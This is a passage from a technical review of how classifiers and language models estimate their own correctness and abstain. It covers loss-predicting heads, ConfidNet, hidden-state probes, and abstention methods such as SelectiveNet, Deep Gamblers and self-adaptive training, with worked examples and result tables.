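| p and the input | A separate regression model | Miscalibration in groups recognisable from the input |
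| Also internal features | A small head on the classifier's last layers | Miscalibration in groups recognisable from those features |
| Also outside features | A patient's history, or another model's features | Miscalibration in groups that the input may not reveal |

A head given only p can't help in the example, because p is 0.7 in both groups. The classifier computes its internal features from the input, so they contain no information beyond it, but they can give a small head the results of computations it couldn't do itself. Only outside features can add information that can't be computed from the input.

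### Tests on tables and images

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public tabular datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on bank marketing. They trained six kinds of classifier, from naive Bayes to a small neural network. For each classifier, they trained four kinds of regression model to predict its squared loss from the input and p. They then measured a smoothed calibration error in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, and used the largest of these errors as the multicalibration error.

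The higher a classifier's multicalibration error, the larger the loss predictors' advantage over it, whichever regression method they used. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible in every subgroup. The theorem already guarantees some link between multicalibration error and this advantage, but the experiment shows that ordinary regression methods can find multicalibration violations in practice. None of these loss predictors used a network's internal features.

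Rabanser and Papernot tested a setup closer to the heads used in this literature. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and, after each pass, fitted a small network on the other 20% to predict from the classifier's 512 internal features whether its answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over the plain softmax score grew considerably, with or without temperature scaling, but its advantage over self-adaptive training or a deep ensemble did not. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes, the small network had little advantage over the ensemble but a larger one over the other methods.

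These results show that a standard network's confidence can fail to reflect detectable errors, but they show less about ranking than Rabanser and Papernot conclude. Their plots show the change in advantage since the first pass, so a flat curve does not mean that the advantage was zero. An advantage can also come from miscalibration alone. Classifier B in the earlier ten-prediction example has no ranking error, but a head could predict its mistakes far better than its overconfident scores do.

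### The consequence for networks with two heads

Suppose a network has one head that predicts the class and another that predicts the loss. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that, at the end of training, either the loss head predicts the loss only slightly better than the entropy of the class head's own probabilities does, or those probabilities are not as good as they could be, so the loss head should be redundant in a well-trained network.

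The first widely used loss head fits this account. Yoo and Kweon (2019) built it in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* to choose which unlabelled images people should label next. It reads features from several layers of the network and outputs one number. Training it to match the loss directly worked poorly, because the losses shrink as the network improves. They instead compared examples in pairs and penalised the head unless it gave the higher-loss example a clearly higher number. A head trained this way only ranks examples by loss, so its output would need rescaling before it could be used to correct probabilities.

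On CIFAR-10, choosing images by predicted loss led to a final accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 90.6% for predictive entropy and 87.6% for random choice. Predictive entropy is the self-entropy when the loss is cross-entropy, so the small difference between the first two is consistent with the theory. However, the retrained classifier's accuracy is only an indirect test of the loss estimates.

The head helped more in locating human body joints, where the network outputs heat maps rather than class probabilities and has no natural entropy measure. The head's output had a correlation of 0.68 with the true loss, compared with 0.45 for an entropy that Yoo and Kweon computed from the heat maps.

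### Where a second output can still help

The theorem covers two classes, but most networks in this literature have more. Part of the argument carries over if "class 1" becomes "the answer is right" and p becomes the softmax score. A head can then improve on the softmax score only where that score is systematically off. Even there the correction is incomplete, because the head may show that a confidence of 0.7 in "cat" should be 0.5 without showing whether the other 0.2 belongs to "dog" or "fox". *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea differently, by examining whether a language model's entropy matches its average log loss.

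A head may also improve the classifier during training and become redundant only at the end. Gollakota and colleagues compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. The discriminator helps train an image generator by classifying images as real or generated, and ideally it ends up unable to tell them apart. Methods differ on whether they let the head influence the classifier. Yoo and Kweon let the head's training signal reach the classifier for the first 120 of 200 passes through the training data. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) blocks this signal throughout training, on the grounds that it interferes with the classifier's own task.

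The clearest case for a second output is when it can use information the classifier lacks. For example, a hospital using a classifier trained only on X-rays may also have patients' histories and doctors' notes. The histories might predict the classifier's errors even if no pattern in the X-rays does. New labelled data can also help. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that without such information or data, a learned rule is unlikely to improve on the probabilities of an already accurate model.

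"When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?" studies cascades, in which a small model answers easy inputs and passes the rest to a larger one. Training a separate rule to decide which inputs to pass on brought little or no gain over using the small model's confidence when both models were accurate generalists. Learned rules helped when the larger model was a specialist in dogs, when some classes had random labels, and when class frequencies changed between training and testing. In those cases the best choice depends on how much more likely the larger model is to be right, which the small model's confidence doesn't estimate. Even then, a learned rule with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units could overfit badly.

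Finally, a user who cannot retrain a classifier does not necessarily need a separate head, because they can still correct the classifier's probabilities from outside. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such post-processing can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error. Corrected probabilities are also more versatile than a loss head, which works for only one loss. Gollakota and colleagues show how to train a single predictor whose self-entropy estimates loss nearly as well as the best loss predictors in a given class, for a whole family of proper losses. A separate head is still convenient when the classifier's answers must stay the same, since a corrected probability can fall below 0.5 and change the answer.

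### When the softmax score is the best selector

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) treat selective classification as a statistical test, where each decision to accept or reject an answer is a choice between the hypotheses that it is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, accepting x when p_c(x) / p_w(x) is above a threshold lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones.

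Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the chance q(x) that the answer is right:

q / (1 − q) = (p_c / p_w) · a / (1 − a)

where a is the classifier's overall accuracy. The ratio rises with q, so ranking inputs by q is optimal. If the softmax score equals q at every input, no other score computed from the same input can select better.

This condition is much stricter than an ECE of zero. The classifier that outputs 0.7 for both groups has no calibration error, but its score differs from q on every input. The condition is also stricter than selection alone requires, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. An overconfident softmax score can therefore still be an optimal selector.

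The result also assumes that all errors are equally serious. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the best rule accepts inputs in order of expected loss divided by expected reward. If a missed cancer is more serious than a false alarm, the softmax score alone no longer gives the right order.

Heng and Soh also measured how far real softmax scores are from optimal. One alternative was the gap between the two largest logits. Others compared an input's internal features with those of training examples that the classifier had got right and wrong. These are the AURC values, for which lower is better:

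| Classifier and data | Softmax score | Logit gap | Best combination with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, ImageNet | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.119 |

The classifier's answers are the same within each row, so the differences come only from the ordering. On ImageNet, the logit gap accounts for over 80% of the improvement for both models. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities, so most of the improvement came from information already in the classifier's output. On the reviews, the logit gap did slightly worse than the softmax score, and adding features lowered the AURC by only 0.003.

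## Confidence heads trained to predict correctness

A confidence head learns from examples how a classifier's internal features relate to its mistakes, whereas the logit gap is a fixed formula. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a head for image classifiers, called ConfidNet. Other heads differ mainly in which number they predict and where they get their examples of mistakes.

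### The true class probability

ConfidNet learns to predict the true class probability (TCP), the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If a photograph shows a dog and the classifier gives cat 0.85 and dog 0.05, the softmax score is 0.85 and the TCP is 0.05. When the classifier is right, the two are equal.

With K classes, a TCP above 1/2 guarantees a right answer, because the other classes share less than 1/2. A TCP below 1/K guarantees a wrong one, because the probabilities average 1/K and some other class must be above that average. With ten classes, the limits are 0.5 and 0.1:

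| TCP | Probabilities of the other nine classes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 in total | Right |
| 0.30 | About 0.078 each | Right |
| 0.30 | 0.50 for one class, 0.025 for each of the others | Wrong |
| 0.08 | 0.92 in total, so at least 0.102 for one class | Wrong |

When the true class probability (TCP) is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, the answer can be right or wrong. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the TCPs of right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10, possibly because overconfident networks put most of their probability on one class. Dividing TCP by the largest softmax probability removes the overlap, since the ratio is 1 for every right answer and lower for every wrong one.

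These guarantees apply to the actual TCP, which requires the label to compute. On a new image, the head can only estimate the TCP, and its estimate can be high even when the classifier is wrong.

The estimate is also not the chance that the answer is right. If η_k is the true chance of class k and p_k is the classifier's probability for it, a head trained by squared error does best by predicting the average TCP, Σ η_k p_k. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right:

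| Class probabilities | Chance that the answer is right | Average TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average TCP is higher for the bottom row than for the middle row, although the middle row's answer is more likely to be right. A head trained on plain right/wrong labels has the better target in principle, because its ideal output is the chance of being right. If TCP works better in practice, it is probably because a head can learn it more easily from limited data.

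### How ConfidNet learns it

Training has three steps:

1. Train the classifier with cross-entropy and freeze it.
2. Feed the features from its second-to-last layer into a small network of five fully connected layers, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. Train this head on the training images to minimise the squared difference between its output and the TCP.
3. Copy the encoder, which is the part of the classifier that computes the features. Fine-tune the copy together with the head, with a lower learning rate and without dropout.

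The original encoder still produces the answers, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. Adding a second encoder roughly doubles the computation for each image.

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with the softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score. Trust Score is the distance from an input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by its distance to the predicted class. The paper's main measure was AUPR-Error, the area under the curve of precision against recall for catching errors. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Ranking answers at random gives a score about equal to the error rate, so values from different datasets are not comparable.

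| Dataset and measure (%) | Softmax score | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), AUPR-Error | 48.18 | 43.87 | 43.32 | 50.72 |
| SVHN, AUROC | 93.20 | 92.85 | 92.16 | 93.44 |
| CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error | 45.36 | 46.40 | 38.10 | 49.94 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 91.53 | 92.08 | 88.47 | 92.12 |
| CIFAR-100, AUPR-Error | 71.99 | 72.59 | 66.82 | 73.68 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 85.67 | 86.09 | 84.17 | 86.28 |

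ConfidNet ranked first in every row, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.6 points above that of the softmax score and practically tied with that of Monte Carlo dropout. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with five runs per method. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet improved on the softmax score's AUPR-Error (53.72 versus 48.37) and AUROC (92.05 versus 91.18). Both gains were larger than the variation between runs.

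The longer study also reported AURC. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC than ConfidNet (0.101 against 0.108), even though its AUROC was slightly lower. Subtracting excess AURC from AURC leaves a quantity that depends only on accuracy, which implies error rates of about 31% for Monte Carlo dropout and 33% for the classifier that ConfidNet monitors. Averaging many passes made the predictions more accurate, whereas ConfidNet cannot improve its classifier's predictions.

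### Which parts of ConfidNet matter

On CIFAR-10, a head trained with binary cross-entropy on right/wrong labels reached an AUPR-Error of 47.95, compared with 49.94 for the TCP head and 45.36 for the softmax score. More than half of the TCP head's gain over the softmax score came from adding a trained head. A head trained only to rank right answers above wrong ones did worse than the softmax score, at 44.04. The TCP head may have an advantage because its targets vary even among right answers, whereas a right/wrong label is 1 for all of them.

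Fine-tuning the copied encoder mattered more than the 2019 paper suggested. In that paper, it raised AUPR-Error on CIFAR-100 from 72.68 to 73.68. In the five-run study, it raised the average from 71.30 to 73.55. The plain softmax score also averaged 71.30, so Corbière and colleagues' own figures show no gain on CIFAR-100 until the copied encoder is fine-tuned, although they write that the head clearly improves on the baselines even without this step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the head on frozen features raised AUPR-Error for a small convolutional network from 36.08 to 44.54.

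### The shortage of errors

A confidence head needs examples of mistakes, and a well-trained classifier makes few on its own training data. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a classifier with 95% training accuracy makes 2,500 mistakes, and one with 99.9% makes 50. At 99.9%, the true class probability (TCP) is also close to 1 on nearly all the other images, so it carries little more information than a right/wrong label.

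Holding out some images gives the head mistakes of the kind that the classifier will make on new data, but leaves fewer images for training the classifier. It may not give more mistakes either. If the classifier is right on 95% of new images, a held-out tenth of CIFAR-10 contains only 250 errors. Corbière and colleagues measured the effect on AUPR-Error:

| Dataset and network | Softmax score | Head trained on the training set | Head trained on a held-out tenth |
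|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25 | 59.72 | 38.22 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 46.20 | 48.64 | 43.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 53.72 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 73.82 |

On the two digit datasets, the head trained on held-out images did worse than no head. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly better than the head trained on the training set. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.56% of its 45,000 training images but only 65.96% of the 5,000 held-out images. It made about 2,000 mistakes on the training images and 1,700 on the held-out ones, so the head trained on held-out images had nearly as many mistakes to learn from.

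Another way to get more mistakes is to make the training images harder with aggressive data augmentation, such as heavy distortion, as Corbière and colleagues suggest. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) creates artificial failures for classifiers that combine two sources, such as video and motion data. The method swaps part of the features between the two sources and trains the network to assign the result partly to an extra outlier class. It has no confidence head and still uses the softmax score at test time, but the same swapping could provide failures for training a head.

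### A head that pays for hints

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, train a confidence output without telling it which answers are wrong. They compare training to an exam in which a student can ask for hints and loses a few points for each one. The network outputs class probabilities p and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the loss uses a mixture of p and the correct label y:

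p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

A low c moves the mixture towards the correct label and lowers the cross-entropy. The loss therefore includes a penalty of −λ log c to stop the network from always outputting c = 0.

If t is the TCP, the total loss on one example is −log(1 − c(1 − t)) − λ log c. Its minimum is at

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − t)),

or at c = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With λ = 1 and t = 0.1, the best confidence is 0.56, which lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.28. Once t reaches 0.5, a hint costs more than it saves. The best c therefore rises with the TCP until it reaches 1, so this head learns something close to ConfidNet's target. It has to output c without knowing the label, so it learns which inputs tend to need hints. At test time there are no hints, and c serves as the confidence.

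The method needed three adjustments:

- **A budget.** The confidence tended to drift to 1 for every image. DeVries and Taylor therefore adjust λ during training to keep the average of −log c near a fixed budget, usually 0.3.
- **Hints on half the images.** With hints available everywhere, the network sometimes relied on them instead of learning difficult class boundaries.
- **Strong augmentation.** When the network classified every training image correctly, it began to give low confidence to easy ones. The budget probably contributes to this, because an average of 0.3 corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.74 even when no image needs a hint.

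Training the confidence output together with the classifier can change the classifier's answers. On CIFAR-10, the error rates of three networks rose by 0.16 to 0.22 points, while on SVHN they fell by about 0.1 point. DeVries and Taylor mainly tested whether low confidence identifies images from outside the training classes. On one network, a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 19.2% of outside images, compared with 41.6% for the softmax score. This is only indirect evidence about errors on images from the training classes, and those errors are usually harder to separate from correct answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still examines the method among other confidence scores.

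### Predicting the loss on unseen examples

Cross-entropy loss is −log TCP, so a head that predicts the loss, like Yoo and Kweon's, has a closely related target on a different scale. TCPs of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01, but their losses are 4.6 and 9.2. Squared error on the loss would therefore give much more weight to differences among severe mistakes than squared error on TCP would. Yoo and Kweon's pairwise training avoids this.

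Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, object that such heads learn from the classifier's errors on its own training examples, which are smaller than its errors on new ones. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, trains a separate error predictor on examples that the classifier has not learned from. Without a held-out set, they split the training data into K parts, train a temporary classifier on all but one part and record its losses on the part left out. Repeating this with other splits gives many out-of-sample errors without permanently setting aside any training data. This requires training several extra classifiers, whose mistakes may differ from those of the final one.

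DEUP then takes the predicted loss and subtracts an estimate of the loss that ambiguous inputs make unavoidable. Suppose the true chances of two classes are 0.7 and 0.3, and the classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1. Its expected cross-entropy is 0.76, but outputting the true chances would still give 0.61. The difference of 0.15 is the excess risk, which better training could remove. Excess risk is useful for choosing which examples to label next, but the full predicted loss is more useful for catching errors, because ambiguous inputs cause errors too.

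In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Lahlou and colleagues set the unavoidable loss to zero and split the data by class, so the temporary classifiers were evaluated on classes absent from their training data. They tested the result on house numbers from SVHN. DEUP's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual loss on these images, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for Monte Carlo dropout. DEUP and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.933 for distinguishing the house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The error predictor's inputs included an estimate of how common similar training images were and an uncertainty estimate from another model. Training everything took about as much compute as training an ensemble of five.

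### Vision-language models

Errors are plentiful when the classifier has never trained on the task. CLIP, a vision-language model, can classify images into classes it was never specifically trained to recognise. It turns an image and a list of class names into vectors and applies a softmax to their similarities. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on 13 datasets. It was right 62.7% of the time on average, but only 35.8% on satellite images from EuroSAT.

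Lafon and colleagues first tested a loss head that receives only the image vector, in the style of ConfidNet and of Yoo and Kweon's head. On ImageNet, its AUROC for errors was 78.7%, compared with 80.8% for the softmax score. On CC12M, a collection of web images with captions, it was 74.4%, compared with 88.8% for the softmax score. CLIP's task on CC12M is to match each image to one of 1,024 captions, which change from batch to batch, and the head has no information about these captions.

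ViLU adds this information. Its head receives the image vector, the vector of the predicted class name or caption, and a weighted mixture of all the candidates' vectors, with weights that depend on the image. These are the AUROCs as Lafon and colleagues added inputs:

| Score or inputs to the head (%) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 89.9 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Image only | 96.4 | 78.7 | 74.0 |
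| Image and predicted text | 97.9 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Image, predicted text and all candidates | 98.3 | 89.5 | 95.2 |

On ImageNet, nearly all of the improvement came from giving the head CLIP's predicted class. On CC12M, the head also needed the competing captions.

ViLU predicts whether the classifier is right or wrong, rather than predicting its loss, and gives extra weight to whichever outcome would otherwise have too little influence on training. On ImageNet, with the same inputs and no weighting, training on right/wrong labels gave an AUROC of 88.6%, while training with squared error on the loss gave 84.8%. ConfidNet found the opposite. A plausible reason is that CLIP makes enough mistakes for the head to learn from right/wrong labels, so the head has less need for a finer-grained target.

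ViLU's large gains also depend on labelled data from each dataset, which CLIP's softmax score does not use. When Lafon and colleagues trained the head on CC12M and applied it to 12 other datasets, most of the advantage disappeared. At a 95% true positive rate, its average false positive rate was 68.6%, against 70.5% for the softmax score. They write that ViLU did better on all 12 datasets, but their table shows it did worse on four (CIFAR-10, Food101, DTD and StanfordCars). On StanfordCars, its false positive rate was 84.1%, against 73.4% for the softmax score.

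### Is a language model's answer correct?

A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability. These probabilities depend partly on wording, since a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Researchers therefore often freeze the model and train a small head, called a probe, on its hidden states, which are the internal vectors it computes for each token.

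Confidence heads usually have enough errors to train on. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) trained a probe on 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model got 400 wrong. The probe read only the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on similar problems.

AUROCs are lower on harder questions. On financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that a hidden-state probe reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 across several models and datasets. The best score based on token probabilities reached 0.59 to 0.71, and asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.66 to 0.73.

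Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, ran a broader comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. A larger model labelled each answer as right or wrong, and human checkers agreed with 98 of 100 labels. The detector combined hidden states with token probabilities, attention patterns and the contributions of individual layers. It trained on three datasets of questions that require several steps, and the test included three datasets of simpler questions that it had never seen. The alternatives included methods that generate ten more answers and check whether they agree. These are the AUROCs when the model answered from memory:

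| Method | Familiar datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| All four signals | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Best sampling method | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.921 |

Hidden states provided most of the useful information, and the other signals helped a little more on unfamiliar datasets. Sampling scored highest on TriviaQA, where the model answered 71% of the questions correctly. The combined detector scored highest on the other two unfamiliar datasets, though its leads were not statistically significant. It also doesn't require generating extra answers. When the model was also given a relevant passage, the detector scored highest on all four tests.

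A wrong answer that the model repeats every time is the hardest case for sampling, because all the samples agree. *Confidently Wrong* looked separately at answers that models gave in eight out of eight attempts. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, its probe still beat the best output-based score by 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC. On factual questions, however, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) did not detect consistently wrong answers. The tasks may explain the difference, since a mistake in a financial calculation could leave traces that a false belief about a fact does not.

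If wrong answers in the training data are longer or phrased differently, a probe can also succeed by detecting those differences instead of correctness. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balanced its training labels so that an answer's wording alone could not reveal whether it was right. Probes trained this way on TriviaQA beat conventional ones in five of six tests on other datasets.

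Question difficulty is another shortcut. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to a model's hidden states 48 tokens into its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features such as length and 0.641 for a simple classifier that used the words. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same visible text predicted correctness about as well across different questions, so much of the probe's signal was also available from the question and the opening of the reasoning. The sample was also small, with only 45 wrong answers among 412.

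For longer reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a probe to update its estimate after every step. Training requires only a label for the final answer, and the probe's estimates were well calibrated on new problems without temperature scaling. Of the other methods tested that don't use hidden states, the best at detecting failures used eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

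Users of a commercial model usually can't access its hidden states, so *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses the probe during training. The probe scores the model's own answers, and fine-tuning teaches the model to state those scores in place of its original confidence. On factual questions, the probe was far better calibrated than the model's original statements. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

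## An extra output for abstaining

A confidence head estimates whether an answer is right, and someone then has to choose a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer. Other methods add an output for abstaining and train it with the classifier, so the network can avoid part of the loss on inputs it would probably get wrong.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule for when to abstain, which Chow published in 1970, puts a fixed price on it. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. If η_k is the true chance of class k, answering with the most likely class costs 1 − max η_k on average. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the resulting rule for any number of classes:

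answer if max η_k > 1 − c, and abstain otherwise.

With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the system answers only when its chance of being right is above 80%. With K classes, the most likely one always has a chance of at least 1/K, so the system never abstains if the penalty is above 1 − 1/K.

The rule does not require exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the classifier should answer whether its chance of being correct is 0.88 or 0.96. A network could therefore learn directly which inputs to decline, which is easier in principle than learning every probability. But a classifier with accurate probabilities needs no extra output, because a threshold on its softmax score implements the rule.

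The penalty for abstaining can be hard to set relative to the penalty for an error when the two have different units, such as a physician's time and a patient's health. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* covers two alternatives. One is to set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage, and the other is to fix the coverage and minimise selective risk.

### SelectiveNet: a target coverage

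Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, fix the coverage. Their network has a shared body and three heads. The prediction head outputs class probabilities. The selection head outputs a number g between 0 and 1, and the system answers if g is high enough. The auxiliary head is a second classifier that they use only during training. The loss is

L = α · [ Σ g_i ℓ_i / Σ g_i + λ · max(0, τ − average g)² ] + (1 − α) · L_aux

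where ℓ_i is the prediction head's cross-entropy on example i, τ is the target coverage and L_aux is the auxiliary head's ordinary average loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. With g = 1 for all four, the first term is 0.6. Setting g to 0 for the last image lowers it to 0.13 without a penalty. Dropping the third image as well would lower it to 0.10, but coverage would fall to 50% and the penalty would be 32 × 0.25² = 2.

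Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. But a network that followed this strategy to the extreme would concentrate on a fraction of the training images before it had learned useful features, and would overfit to the wrong ones. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss always covers every image.

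Because of this specialisation, each target coverage needs its own network. Coverage on new images also misses the target. Networks trained for 75% coverage on CIFAR-10 classified 80.2% of the test images. A softmax threshold chosen on the training images missed by more, with 64.2% coverage, probably because networks are more confident on images they have trained on.

Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by choosing the threshold on held-out images, which need no labels. With n images, the true coverage is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.9 percentage points.

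### Deep Gamblers: a reserve with a payoff

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. A gambler starts with one unit of money, bets p_k on each class k and keeps p_0 in reserve. Every unit bet on the true class y pays o units, bets on other classes are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. The gambler ends up with o · p_y + p_0, and the loss is

L = −log(o · p_y + p_0)

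The bets and the reserve come from an ordinary softmax with one extra logit. If the reserve is zero, the loss is cross-entropy minus the constant log o.

The payoff determines when full abstention is best. Suppose the gambler has everything in reserve and considers moving a small amount ε to class k. The final wealth would be 1 + (o − 1)ε if class k wins and 1 − ε if it does not, so the expected logarithm of wealth would change by about

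η_k (o − 1) ε − (1 − η_k) ε = (o · η_k − 1) ε

This is positive only if η_k is above 1/o. If no class has a probability above 1/o, no small bet raises the expected logarithm. Because the expected logarithm is a concave function of the bets, no larger bet or combination of bets raises it either, so full abstention is optimal. Chow's rule has the same cut-off when the penalty for abstaining is 1 − 1/o.

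Liu and colleagues prove what the gambler should do at the two extremes of o. If o is below 1, every bet loses money on average, so the gambler should always abstain. If o is above the number of classes, spreading the money over all of them guarantees a profit, so the gambler should keep nothing in reserve.

Between the extremes, the best reserve is not always a good guide to the chance of being right. These are the optimal reserves for three inputs at o = 2.2, the payoff that worked best on CIFAR-10:

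| True class probabilities | Chance that the best answer is right | Optimal reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the bottom row, betting half the money on each of the two classes returns 1.1 units whichever wins, so keeping a reserve would only reduce the profit. A system that abstains when the reserve is high would decline the middle input before the bottom one, even though the middle input's answer is more likely to be right. This happens with two-way ties at any payoff above 2. The true class probabilities would give the right order.

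Liu and colleagues note that the optimal reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities without training. They see better internal features as the main benefit of their loss, and show plots in which the classes are more clearly separated than in an ordinary network.

Low payoffs also make training difficult. With ten classes, an untrained network typically gives each a probability of about 10%, so abstaining on everything is initially the best option at any payoff below 10. On CIFAR-10, networks with payoffs below 6.3 kept abstaining on everything. Liu and colleagues therefore trained these networks with cross-entropy for the first 100 passes.

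### Self-adaptive training: a running average of predictions

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, began with a different problem, wrong labels in the training data. Networks tend to learn the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so predictions from the middle of training can help to correct the labels. Self-adaptive training (SAT) gives each image a target t, which starts as the label. After an initial period, 60 passes by default, it updates the target on every pass:

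t ← 0.9 · t + 0.1 · p

where p is the network's current prediction. When Huang and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the largest entry in the final target was the correct class for 94.6% of the training images. The network's test accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 81.8% for ordinary training with early stopping.

For selective classification, they add an abstain class with probability p_0 and use the loss

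L = −[ t_y log p_y + (1 − t_y) log p_0 ]

where t_y is the target's value for the labelled class. At t_y = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. If an image has the label "dog" but the network keeps giving "dog" a probability of 0.1, t_y falls to 0.41 after ten updates and 0.21 after twenty. By then, almost four fifths of the weight is on the abstain class.

For a fixed target, the loss is lowest at p_y = t_y and p_0 = 1 − t_y. Since t_y averages the network's past probabilities for the label, the abstain output learns roughly one minus the true class probability, which ConfidNet's head predicts. Like that head, it therefore learns little from images that the network has memorised. Socrates Loss, from Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, also adds an unknown class.

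### Fewer errors to catch

Huang and colleagues compared SAT with figures from the earlier papers. These are the error rates among answered CIFAR-10 images, in percent:

| Coverage | SAT | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05 | 6.12 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 95% | 3.37 | 3.49 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
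| 70% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

At 90% coverage, SAT's error rate is a third lower than that of the softmax score, but its network is also more accurate at full coverage, where neither abstains. Out of 1,000 images, the ordinary network misclassifies 67.9, and using its softmax score to abstain on 100 images leaves 26.0 errors. The SAT network misclassifies 60.5, and 17.4 remain after it abstains on 100. SAT thus leaves 8.6 fewer errors, but its classifier made 7.4 fewer before abstaining. Abstaining removes almost the same number of errors in both systems, 41.9 with the softmax score and 43.1 with SAT.

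This calculation cannot fully separate the two effects, because abstaining based on the softmax score might have avoided the same mistakes that SAT avoids. The table does not show the accuracy of SelectiveNet's classifier. The SelectiveNet entry at full coverage is the same as the ordinary network's, and Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet only for target coverages of 70% to 95%.

### The same network with a different score

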